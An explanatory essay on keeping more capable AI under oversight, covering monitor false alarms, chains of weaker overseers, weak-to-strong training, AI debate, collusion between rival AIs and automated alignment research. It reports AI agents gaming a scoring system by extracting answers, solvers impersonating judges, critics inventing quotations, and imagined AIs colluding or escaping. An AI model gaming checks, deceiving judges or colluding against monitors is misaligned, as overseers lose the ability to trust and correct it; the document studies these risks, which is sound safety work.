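As long as people don't relax their other precautions, the overseer is one more safeguard in the formula. It has its own chance of missing a problem, and it can also fail for the same reason as the other safeguards. It adds the most when its weaknesses differ from theirs, so a copy of the AI it is watching would be a poor choice.

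Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an AI carries out a million tasks a day, one of them dangerous, and that the overseer wrongly stops 1 in 1,000 harmless tasks. It will trigger about 1,000 shutdowns a day, of which at most one is justified. Staff must decide after each shutdown whether to restart the system, but the signal comes with no explanation, and they rely on the overseer because they can't recognise the danger themselves. They will probably get used to restarting the system. If the developer makes the overseer less sensitive to reduce false alarms, it will miss more real dangers.

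A justified shutdown makes an error recoverable only if it comes before the harm is done and stops the AI. Barrett and colleagues note that a model that had copied itself to computers outside the company would be much harder to shut down. The shutdown also has to be safe. A company can switch off a research assistant with little harm, but an AI that runs a power grid may be as hard to stop safely as an aircraft engine in flight. Developers who want to rely on shutdown would have to keep the AI out of jobs that can't be interrupted safely.

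## Can weaker AIs keep stronger ones in check, one step at a time?

An overseer that can only trigger a shutdown still has to recognise when the other AI is dangerous, and this gets harder as the capability gap widens. Nested oversight is meant to keep that gap small at every step. It is a form of scalable oversight, a term for methods aimed at letting a weaker overseer supervise a more capable system.

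A commenter on *Godzilla Strategies* used the example of a Tokyo policeman to explain how this might work. The policeman is not a monster, and he and the mayor can understand each other. He trains a slightly more powerful policeman, perhaps with help from colleagues, and makes sure the new one does what he wants. The new policeman then trains a more powerful one, and so on. If every step works, Tokyo ends up with a police force that can handle Mega-Godzilla and still does what the mayor wants. If the method stops working partway, a policeman who is still loyal tells the mayor "sorry, the next gen would really be a Godzilla", and the training stops. The commenter didn't claim that the first step or the training would work.

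Wentworth replied by imagining a hundred creatures ranging gradually from a policeman to Godzilla. Each tries to restrain the next, and the mayor tries to steer Godzilla through the policeman. To him, this looked as if someone had found the original plan too simple and added "a hundred levels of recursion to make ABSOLUTELY SURE that something goes wrong".

The arithmetic supports him if every link has to hold. If each link has a 99% chance of holding, independently of the others, a chain of 100 holds only about 37% of the time. For the whole chain to hold 99% of the time, each link could fail only about once in 10,000 tries.

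In reply, a commenter proposed several interlinked chains, so that people could survive a broken link, much as Tokyo survives having a few corrupt officers. This could help a great deal. If three officers check every recruit and the majority decides, as in the computer memory example, a chain of 100 holds 97% of the time even if each officer is wrong 1% of the time. But if a shared cause fools all three officers in just 0.5% of cases, the chain holds only 59% of the time, so a developer who used language models as the officers couldn't count on 97%.

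The loyal policeman's warning is the most attractive part of the proposal because an error is recoverable if the chain stops in time. But he has to recognise the danger before the next policeman can do harm, and the mayor has to accept a force that may be too weak for the job. In *Utilizing AI for Alignment*, Eli recounts a conversation in which Wentworth, speaking off the cuff, agreed that weak AIs can help somewhat with alignment but doubted that AIs that aren't yet scary could help enough. If they can't, the mayor can stop when he gets a warning halfway up the chain, but he will have no defence against a Mega-Godzilla that someone else is building.

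### The odds that a whole chain holds

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how likely a chain is to hold. They treat each link as a game between an overseer and a more capable adversary that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, the kind that chess players use to compare their strength. The chance that the overseer wins is

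1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where *G* is the overseer's rating at the game and *H* is the adversary's. With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time. An overseer 400 points ahead wins 10 games out of 11 (90.9%), and one 400 points behind wins 1 out of 11 (9.1%).

Each model gets one rating for playing the overseer and another for playing the adversary. The researchers wanted to know how both depend on general ability, which they measured by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected the game ratings to level off at very low and very high general ability. A toddler would lose every game of chess even if she were slightly brighter, and two superintelligences would always draw at noughts and crosses even if one became smarter. The researchers assume that between these plateaus, skill at the game rises in a straight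 line with general ability. A model that gains 100 points of general ability gains 100 points at the game if the slope is 1, and 200 if it is 2.

They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 16 can't lose, because any reply leaves the total within four of 21. The same reasoning makes 11, 6 and 1 winning numbers, so a perfect player who goes first says 1 and always wins. Language models wrote programs to play the game. The programs' ratings stayed low among the weakest models, climbed as models became more capable, and levelled off once models found the winning method. Some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern, perhaps because Chatbot Arena votes partly reflect what people like, not only how capable a model is.

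For the whole chain, Engels and colleagues multiply the chances of the separate links, since every one has to hold. When both slopes are 1 and the steps are equal, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + 10^((d − g + g/n)/400))^n

where *n* is the number of steps, *g* is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system, and *d* is how far the final system's rating as an adversary is above the first overseer's rating as an overseer. The part *d* − *g* describes a match between an overseer and an adversary of the same general ability. The part *g*/*n* is the extra lead that the adversary has because it is one step more capable.

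Suppose the general gap is 400 points. The table gives the results when the final system is the better player at the game (*d* = 400) and when it is the worse one (*d* = −400).

| Number of steps | Final system rated 400 above the first overseer | Final system rated 400 below the first overseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 88.2% |
| 100 | almost 0% | 36.1% |

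When the final system is rated 400 points above the first overseer, an overseer and an adversary of the same general ability are evenly matched. Smaller steps can never raise each overseer's chance of success above 50%, so every extra step makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

If the first overseer and the final system are 400 points apart in general ability, and the overseer has an 800-point lead over an adversary as capable as itself, it would beat that adversary 99% of the time. Crossing the whole gap in one step halves that lead and lowers the overseer's chance of winning to 90.9%. With two steps, each link has a 96.9% chance of holding, and both hold 94.0% of the time. A third step raises each link to 97.9%, but the added chance of failure slightly outweighs the gain. No link can do better than 99%, however small the step, so a chain of 100 holds only 36% of the time. Wentworth's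 objection to the hundred creatures therefore applies even in a game that strongly favours the overseer, though it doesn't count against a chain of two or three.

With these slopes and a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the overseer would win more than about 73% of its games against an equally capable adversary. If the gap is less than about 240 points, one step is best however large the overseer's advantage. The best number of steps rises with the gap, but Engels and colleagues calculate that it is only about nine for a gap of 1,500 points, even if the overseer's advantage is overwhelming. Splitting the gap can help an overseer that already has a clear advantage over equally capable systems, but it can't create that advantage.

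### Is it easier to catch or to get away?

Whether overseers have such an advantage depends on the task, so the researchers had models play four games against each other. In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out which other player is secretly their enemy. In Debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another says whether the program contains one. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays the monitor that has to stop it, and a third narrates and decides who won.

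The overseers are the villagers, the judge, the model inspecting the program and the monitor. Engels and colleagues fitted a line to each side's ratings and used these to estimate how often the best possible chain would succeed across a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Side that gained more from general ability | Estimated success across a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseers | 13.5% |
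| Debate | Overseers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Adversaries | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseers | 9.4% |

A judge in Debate would be right half the time by tossing a coin, whereas a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins, so Debate's much better figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

The middle column contains some good news. In Debate and Wargames, more capable adversaries did hardly any better than less capable ones, while overseers improved. In Backdoor Code, more capable adversaries did better because more of their hidden faults worked, but the working faults were no harder to detect. However, a chain starts with its weakest overseer, and if that overseer fails, faster improvement among later ones can't make up for it. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for oversight tasks in which the overseer starts with an advantage and gains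 more from extra intelligence than the adversary does.

They compare these failure rates with the standards for other dangerous technologies. The United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below 1 in 100,000 per hour, and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Three of the four games have estimated failure rates between 86% and 91%. These are rates per attempt rather than per hour or year, but no choice of units would make them similar to the aircraft and reactor limits. The overseer's rating at the game would have to be about 1,600 points above the adversary's for a single link to fail only once in 10,000 attempts.

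Developers would also have to succeed repeatedly, because they keep building new systems. Engels and colleagues suggest calculating a "control half-life", the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half, assuming that any failure is permanent. The best chain in the worked example fails 6% of the time. If every generation of AI needed a new chain of that quality, developers would have a roughly even chance of having lost control after eleven generations. They could lengthen the half-life by making each chain more reliable or building new generations less often.

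These estimates are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. The models in the study spanned only 274 points on Chatbot Arena, so the researchers could not observe a gap of 400. They extended the fitted lines, assuming that neither side would plateau. They also tested only single links and calculated the results for chains without running any.

The researchers also ran most of their tests between February and April 2025, and their strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Newer models might be better overseers or better adversaries, and we can't tell from the study which ability will improve faster. The adversaries were ordinary models prompted to play a part. A model that writes a good story about escaping may not be able to escape, and one that wanted to escape might try things a role-playing model wouldn't.

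General ability may also be a poor guide to how well a model oversees others. Across nine models, *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found no clear link between a model's capability and how far it fell short of the best possible monitor, though a sample that small could reveal only a large effect.

Two later works build on the study in other ways. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) argues that measurements of this kind lack a theory of how to allocate oversight, and offers one. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops a procedure with formal guarantees for overseeing AI agents while they are in use. Such guarantees could make a link more reliable, but a chain also needs the system overseen in one link to be a trustworthy overseer in the next.

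### Does passing a check make a system trustworthy?

The study's model assumes that once an overseer has successfully overseen an AI, that AI can be trusted to oversee the next one. This is the study's most doubtful assumption, because winning one of the games doesn't make the overseen AI trustworthy. Villagers who win at Mafia have identified an enemy, who is still an enemy. An inspector who finds a hidden fault in a program has learned not to trust the AI that wrote it to inspect the next program. To continue the chain, someone has to turn the AI that was caught into a reliable overseer, and the games don't include that step.

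A missed fault could also spread up the chain. If a policeman in the middle is secretly corrupt, he can train a successor who does what he himself wants. Even if every later officer faithfully obeys his trainer, the force at the top will still be corrupt. Checking only for that obedience would not reveal the problem.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes how something similar could happen inside a company, which it calls a "misalignment cycle". Each generation of AI agents is more capable than the last and inherits the misalignment of the agents that built it. Staff review only a small part of the agents' work, usually after several layers of other agents have reviewed it. When there is too much to review, staff must either approve work without proper scrutiny or pass more of the review to AI. The cycle doesn't require a sudden explosion in AI capabilities and could begin with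 today's agents. It is an illustration of what might happen, with no estimate of how likely it is.

The cycle depends on faults passing from one generation to the next. They might not if a strong model can learn the intended behavior from a weaker teacher without also learning the teacher's mistakes.

### Can a student be better than its teacher?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained a weak model to do a task, had it label new examples, and then trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. The strong model stood in for a future superhuman AI, and the weak one for its human supervisors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) recounts that the strong model consistently did better than its supervisor, a result Burns and colleagues called weak-to-strong generalisation.

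Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best score − teacher's score)

Suppose the weak teacher gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 90%, its best result, after training on correct answers. If the strong model gets 75% after training on the teacher's answers, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or half of the gap, for a score of 0.5. It would score 0 if it only matched the teacher, 1 if it fully overcame the teacher's mistakes and reached 90%, and about −0.17 if it got only 55%.

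A student can beat its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in its general training, and it can learn from even imperfect labels which of its abilities the task needs. *From Linear to Nonlinear* also describes a theory in which this works when the student can't fit the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher marking essays sometimes writes down the wrong grade by accident. The slips follow no pattern, so a good student will mostly learn what makes an essay good. But if the teacher always gives long essays higher grades, the student can learn to write long essays. Human supervisors make both kinds of mistake, and a consistent weakness for flattery is much more worrying than an occasional slip because it would teach an AI to flatter.

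Later results are mixed. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that students in these experiments still fall short of models that learn from correct answers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a teacher model with about half a billion weights to train a student with about 4 billion to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods by hand and recovered at most 23% of the gap.

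The team then gave the problem to nine AI agents, which reached 0.97 after a combined 800 hours. That would be close to a solution if it carried over to larger models. But when the researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, the score improved by only half a point, which could easily have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied the idea badly and don't think it is fundamentally limited. The agents had also found ways to game the scoring, including extracting some of the correct answers from the scoring system, so the best check on their methods was to try them on new data. Their top method carried over to mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

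Unfamiliar situations are a more basic problem. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that the plain method fails when new examples differ from the training data, often leaving the strong model worse than its weak teachers. They developed a method that learns which of several weak teachers to rely on, and it beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. In nested oversight, however, all the teachers might be wrong about a new situation, because each step up the chain produces a system that can do things its overseers have never seen.

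The student's performance also depends on what it copies from its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) started with a student that scored 56.7% on a mathematics competition and a smaller teacher that scored 51.3%. Training the student to imitate the teacher lowered its score to about 50%. The researchers then compared the teacher with an earlier version that had not yet practised mathematics, and rewarded the student for choices the teacher had become more likely to make after practising. The student's score rose to 63.1%.

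This suggests that developers could pass on a weaker model's useful lessons without its limitations. For example, they might train a small model to be honest, work out what the training changed, and apply the same change to a larger model. However, the small model in this experiment learned from mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check. Nobody can check honesty this way in situations that people can't judge, so the small model could learn to *seem* honest to its graders, and developers would then transfer that behavior to the larger model.

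A strong model might also appear to do what its weak supervisor expects while misbehaving in areas the supervisor can't perceive or evaluate. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) describes this concern, which researchers call weak-to-strong deception. A high average score could hide such behavior, so *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looks separately at cases in which the strong model is confidently wrong and its weak supervisor is unsure. These cases, called "blind-spot deception", show where a supervisor would be least able to correct the model. They don't show that the model meant to mislead anyone, but an honest, mistaken model could do as much harm in such cases as a dishonest one.

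In most of this work the teacher is a smaller model, which may make the problem look easier than it is. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) notes that its weak and strong models differ only in size, whereas future systems may also differ from their supervisors in how they reason and plan. Small and large language models have learned from similar text, but a human supervisor might have much less in common with a superintelligence, which might also understand the supervisor's mistakes well enough to exploit them.

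In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government safety institutes met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their joint report, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, suggests, among other things, measuring how reliable nested oversight is. But the contributors say nobody has verified that the AIs acting as overseers are aligned. They call this a core gap and say the problem is growing as companies use AI for more of their own research and safety checks. They also warn that better oversight methods could increase the danger if companies use them to build systems that humans can no longer reliably monitor.

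## Can humans stay in charge by setting AIs against each other?

In nested oversight, each overseer has to find the faults of a system more capable than itself. Debate gives that job to a rival AI of equal ability, so the human, or a weaker AI standing in for one, only has to decide who has the better case. A commenter on Wentworth's post went further, arguing that people can expect better treatment from powerful AIs that have to compete for their favour.

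### How debate is supposed to work

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AIs on a simple game. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. That AI wins, the other loses, and training pushes both to win.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Neither debater lists the beaches or the Alaskan weather in February, because each does best by attacking the weakest point in the other's case. So the judge has to follow only one line of argument of the many relevant to the question.

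Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy for both debaters, and the judge can get correct answers to questions far beyond the judge's own ability. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two strong programs play on from it and count the score at the end. They say people have to find out by experiment whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

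Debate can also shorten a very long argument. Suppose Alice says that a company's account holds £50,000 after 1,024 transactions, Bob says this is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one transaction. Alice must state the balance after transaction 512. If Bob accepts that figure, they disagree about the second half of the list, and if he rejects it, they disagree about the first half. They repeat this step on the disputed half, and after ten halvings a single transaction is left, which the judge compares with the receipt. Ten more halvings would be enough for a list of more than a million transactions.

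In complexity theory, a judge who can quickly check a proof can settle the problems in a class called NP. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect debaters, the same judge could settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. They call this only an analogy because the proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In a small experiment, they had AIs debate which handwritten digit an image showed. The AIs revealed single pixels to a judge program, and with six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

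### A flaw that nobody can find

The account example works because Bob can add up the transactions himself and see which half contains the mistake. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described what happens when he can't, which people now call the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains it with prime numbers.

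Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a quick test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range, but he doesn't know which.

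If one of the 1,024 steps in Alice's argument is flawed and Bob has to guess which half contains it at each of the ten halvings, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching it. The judge would do equally well by checking one step at random. The other 1,023 times, the judge finds a sound step and Alice wins. The judge would see the same thing if her whole argument were correct, so her win is almost no evidence that it is. The judge would have to check 512 different steps to have a 50% chance of finding the flaw.

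This is worse than the unnoticed error that worries Wentworth, because both AIs know about the error but can't show it to anyone. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, such arguments arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, so a debater might learn to use them without anyone intending it.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proposed an earlier remedy, a set of rules that let an honest debater win with modest computing, even against an opponent that uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form that humans could judge at any point. For a large computer program, this would mean explaining why every piece of the code works, which would undo much of the saving in effort that made debate attractive.

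### Asking for odds instead of a flaw

In the 2025 remedy, prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each part is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that part until a human can judge what remains. Alice gains in proportion to the size of Bob's error if she is right about its direction, and loses if she is wrong.

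Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four parts, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each part a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says his figure is too low, she gains 0.25 if the part is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. On average she gets 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. Saying the figure is too high also gets her nothing on average. Bob knows that one part must be false, so he puts the chance that the whole claim is true at close to zero. Alice therefore gains nothing from the claim itself and no longer benefits from hiding the flaw.

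Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that there is always a way for Bob, using computing power comparable to Alice's, to choose figures that she can't gain on average by challenging. This holds only if she splits claims into a few parts at a time. The computing power Bob needs includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of parts. That factor is 64 for two parts, 4,096 for four, and more than a billion for ten.

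For an honest Alice to win, the proof needs two assumptions. She must be able to answer every smaller question that comes up, and her argument must be stable. Stability means that if each part has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a chance of at most

*ρ* × *ε*

where *ρ* is a number that should be small. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of those studies would have to be worthless before the majority disappeared, and *ρ* is 4. In an argument where all 1,024 steps must hold, *ρ* is 1,024, because a 1 in 1,024 chance of error at each step can be enough to guarantee that one of them is wrong. The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on a lot of overlapping evidence, and it may reject a correct argument that would collapse if any one step failed.

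When an argument is unstable, the judge rejects it, which makes the method less useful but doesn't let a false claim through. That partly answers Wentworth, since people can try again after a plan fails by refusing to approve something. But the guarantee covers Bob's average result over many questions, and the consequences of approving one wrong answer from a superintelligence might be irreversible. The guarantee also assumes that the human judges the last small question correctly and that training produces debaters who play about as well as the theory requires. Wentworth's medieval lord, who had never heard of gunpowder, might have been unable to answer even the smallest question about it.

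An earlier version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof also defined stability wrongly, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the six authors found the error and fixed it.

### What happens with real judges

Early experiments with language models mostly gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. But part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting the hidden text, which is easier than exposing bad reasoning.

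*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) added tests on mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. On every task, debate beat "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that the researchers assign at random. Consultancy is easy to beat, however, if half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked.

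*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) made the comparison fairer. A model proposed its own answer to a programming problem or an abstract puzzle, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer, while in the control condition the proposer defended it alone. The last column of the table shows how much the critic changed the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

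| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they treat this as a hypothesis. The size of the capability gap doesn't explain the results. Debate brought a big improvement with a gap of 8.5 points between the two larger Qwen models, but none with a gap of 13.2 points between the two smaller ones.

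Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and accepting a wrong answer is the kind of mistake that matters most for safety. Nearly all of the benefit came from a single critique, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The study is good evidence for having a critic, but it doesn't support the idea that a judge can follow a long exchange down to one decisive step.

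Those judges were marking models that had not learned to exploit them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems against a smaller Gemini model acting as judge. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. With no critic, accuracy reached 72.6% and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge. By 60% of the way through training, almost all the solver's solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic.

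When the same model also played a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. The stable accuracy matters more than the two extra points, because on questions without known answers developers couldn't tell when to stop training.

The critics learned to fool the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, they won almost every time because long critiques convinced the judge. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but leaves an honest critic less room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge, critics made up quotations from the solutions they were criticising. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. The critics here did so with a judge only about eight points behind the trained solver.

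The most direct evidence about people comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026), in which 507 people judged claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Hearing a single AI argue for one answer didn't help (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts after a debate, giving more weight to confident ones, brought accuracy to 65.3%.

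Debate moved people towards the truth, but individual judges were still wrong about two times in five on questions with two possible answers. Developers can't afford a human judge for every debate in training, and the weaker AI judges that might replace people did worse with debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which could be chance. A small Gemma model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is very unlikely to be chance.

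Carro and colleagues also had AI judges discuss the debates with each other, and found some evidence against the claim that lies are harder to defend. In panels of seven copies of one model, minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 16.5% of the time, while those who had the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where the rates were 11.1% and 27.8% respectively.

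The human judges faced the widest capability gap in these experiments, but nobody measured it directly, because the researchers chose the debaters by their scores on general benchmarks. None of the judges faced anything like a superintelligence, and the 51.7% success rate that Engels and colleagues estimated for debate gives little reason to expect it to work across a wide gap.

Debate might not be safe even if the judge always picked the right winner. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a debater can usually win honestly in many ways and can choose among them for its own reasons. For instance, an AI asked whether a series of bridge designs is safe could answer correctly every time while always picking true examples that make one steel supplier look good. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater can slant its statements slightly without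 hurting its chance of winning, and the total information it conveys about a hidden matter can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper proposes a check for slants that persist across rounds, which would narrow the problem but not remove it.

### Competing for human favour

The commenter's argument from rivalry doesn't need a judge who can follow the AIs' reasoning. Customers get better treatment from competing companies than from a monopoly, even though few customers understand how the products work. Ruthless politicians treat people better when they face an election, and the commenter cites the absence of famines as an example. Small states do better when several superpowers want them as allies. In each case the weaker party has something the stronger ones want and can give it to whichever behaves best.

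The commenter also argued that the choice is between one monster of double size and two ordinary ones that oppose each other, not between one monster and two. The total strength is the same either way, but with two rivals, people may be able to decide which one wins, and they can repeat the contest with the winner's successors.

Wentworth replied that in a fight between Godzillas, humanity is "like an annoying fly". Its help might give a monster a small advantage, but probably less than the monster would lose by taking care not to step on people. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two rival AIs have strengths of 50 and 45, and that people can add 10 to either side, so both rivals have good reason to please them. If the AIs become a hundred times stronger and people don't, the strengths are 5,000 and 4,500, and the 10 that people can add no longer matters to either rival.

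People have considerable bargaining power today because they own the data centres and decide which models to train, run or retire. Debate relies on this power, since the judge's verdict matters to the debaters only while humans control the training. Wentworth expects the advantage to disappear once AI is at or somewhat past human level, because AIs could copy themselves cheaply and coordinate better than people do, though he grants that this assumes they are not too expensive to run. If he is right, rivalry could still protect people for a while, provided they don't hand control of the hardware to the AIs competing for it. He adds that the plan would have other problems even if humanity kept enough bargaining power.

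### What if the rivals make a deal?

Rival AIs can also stop competing. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the research institute MIRI argues this in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. In item 34, he argues that humans can't take part in agreements between superintelligences because humans can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He expects that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other and leave humanity out.

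Item 35 applies this to checks and balances. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and a second AI that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, the two can cooperate without communicating. In a simpler version, the design contains hidden code for a new superintelligence that the checker can see will divide everything between them. In both versions, the human overseers would see only an approved design.

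Collusion requires AIs with goals beyond winning. Within a single debate, one side's gain is the other's loss, so two debaters whose only goal was a favorable verdict would have nothing to trade. Training might produce debaters like that, or it might produce ones that try to win only until they are offered something better, and people observing them could have trouble telling the two kinds apart.

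One of the DeepMind experiments included a mild version of such a deal. Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to persuade the judge that those answers were right. Training rewarded each model for beating the other, and the solver soon ignored its instructions and solved the problems, with roughly the same peak accuracy as when it had no such instructions. So competition can break up a deal that the models have no deeper reason to keep. But an instruction in a prompt is a weak motive, and the researchers left the harder test to later work, using misbehaviour that a model has learned in training.

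The engineer Eric Drexler argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that developers can prevent collusion even among very capable AIs. Developers can use many AIs that differ in how they work and what they know, restrict what the AIs can remember or tell each other, and reward them for exposing one another's mistakes. A conspiracy then has to include every AI that might report it. If ten AIs must approve a design and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing to collude, all ten will agree only about 11% of the time. The AI that produced the design may not try to collude if it expects to be exposed the other 89% of the time.

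This calculation is again weak because it assumes the AIs decide independently. If there is an even chance that some shared cause, such as similar training or the same reasoning about the offer, makes all ten accept, the figure rises from 11% to about 55%. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently intelligent agents would all see the advantage of a deal and act like a single agent, however differently people had built them. Drexler's precautions look more convincing for systems that can't yet verify each other's commitments. Yudkowsky himself says that human-level intelligences can't verify them, though his version with the hidden code doesn't depend on verification.

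Developers would still have to take the precautions. Kenton and colleagues used one model as both solver and critic, and Carro and colleagues used the same model for both debaters. Separate models would have doubled the memory the DeepMind team needed for training. Two copies of one model are also likely to share any hidden aims it has, and if they do, they could collude without bargaining.

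## Can AI be trusted to do the alignment research?

In nested oversight and debate, people design a check and AIs help carry it out. In automated alignment research, AIs would also design the checks and do most of the other work of making their successors safe. People wouldn't have to supervise a superintelligence directly, but they would have to judge whether the research about it was right.

### Each generation studies the next

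Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute set out a simple model of the plan in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They number successive AI systems, which they call agents. Many copies of agent N work alongside human researchers on ways to align the somewhat more capable agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that agent N+1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that assesses agent N+2.

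At first, agents run experiments, build tests and monitor other models, while people set the targets and interpret the evidence. Later, agents invent new methods and measures and write more of the assessments, while people read the results as a funding body would read those of its grants. Once agents are better than people at every relevant task, people hand them the main responsibility for the research.

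Like nested oversight, this approach fails if any step fails. The first agent must not be scheming, because a scheming one could sabotage the work on all the others. Agent N+1 must also do research that people can assess well enough to judge agent N+2. The approach would therefore also fail if an honest agent made mistakes that nobody could spot.

Jan Leike, who now works at Anthropic, is the plan's best-known advocate. In *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), he proposed building an AI aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones. The following year he and Ilya Sutskever led a new "Superalignment" team at OpenAI. It aimed to build a trustworthy AI alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years, according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

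Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that his main reason was that "evaluation is easier than generation" for many tasks, including alignment research. A mathematician can often follow a proof she could never have found, and people might likewise recognise a good alignment method that an AI invented. Leike also said that he didn't know how to align a superintelligence, but that aligning the next model is a much easier problem.

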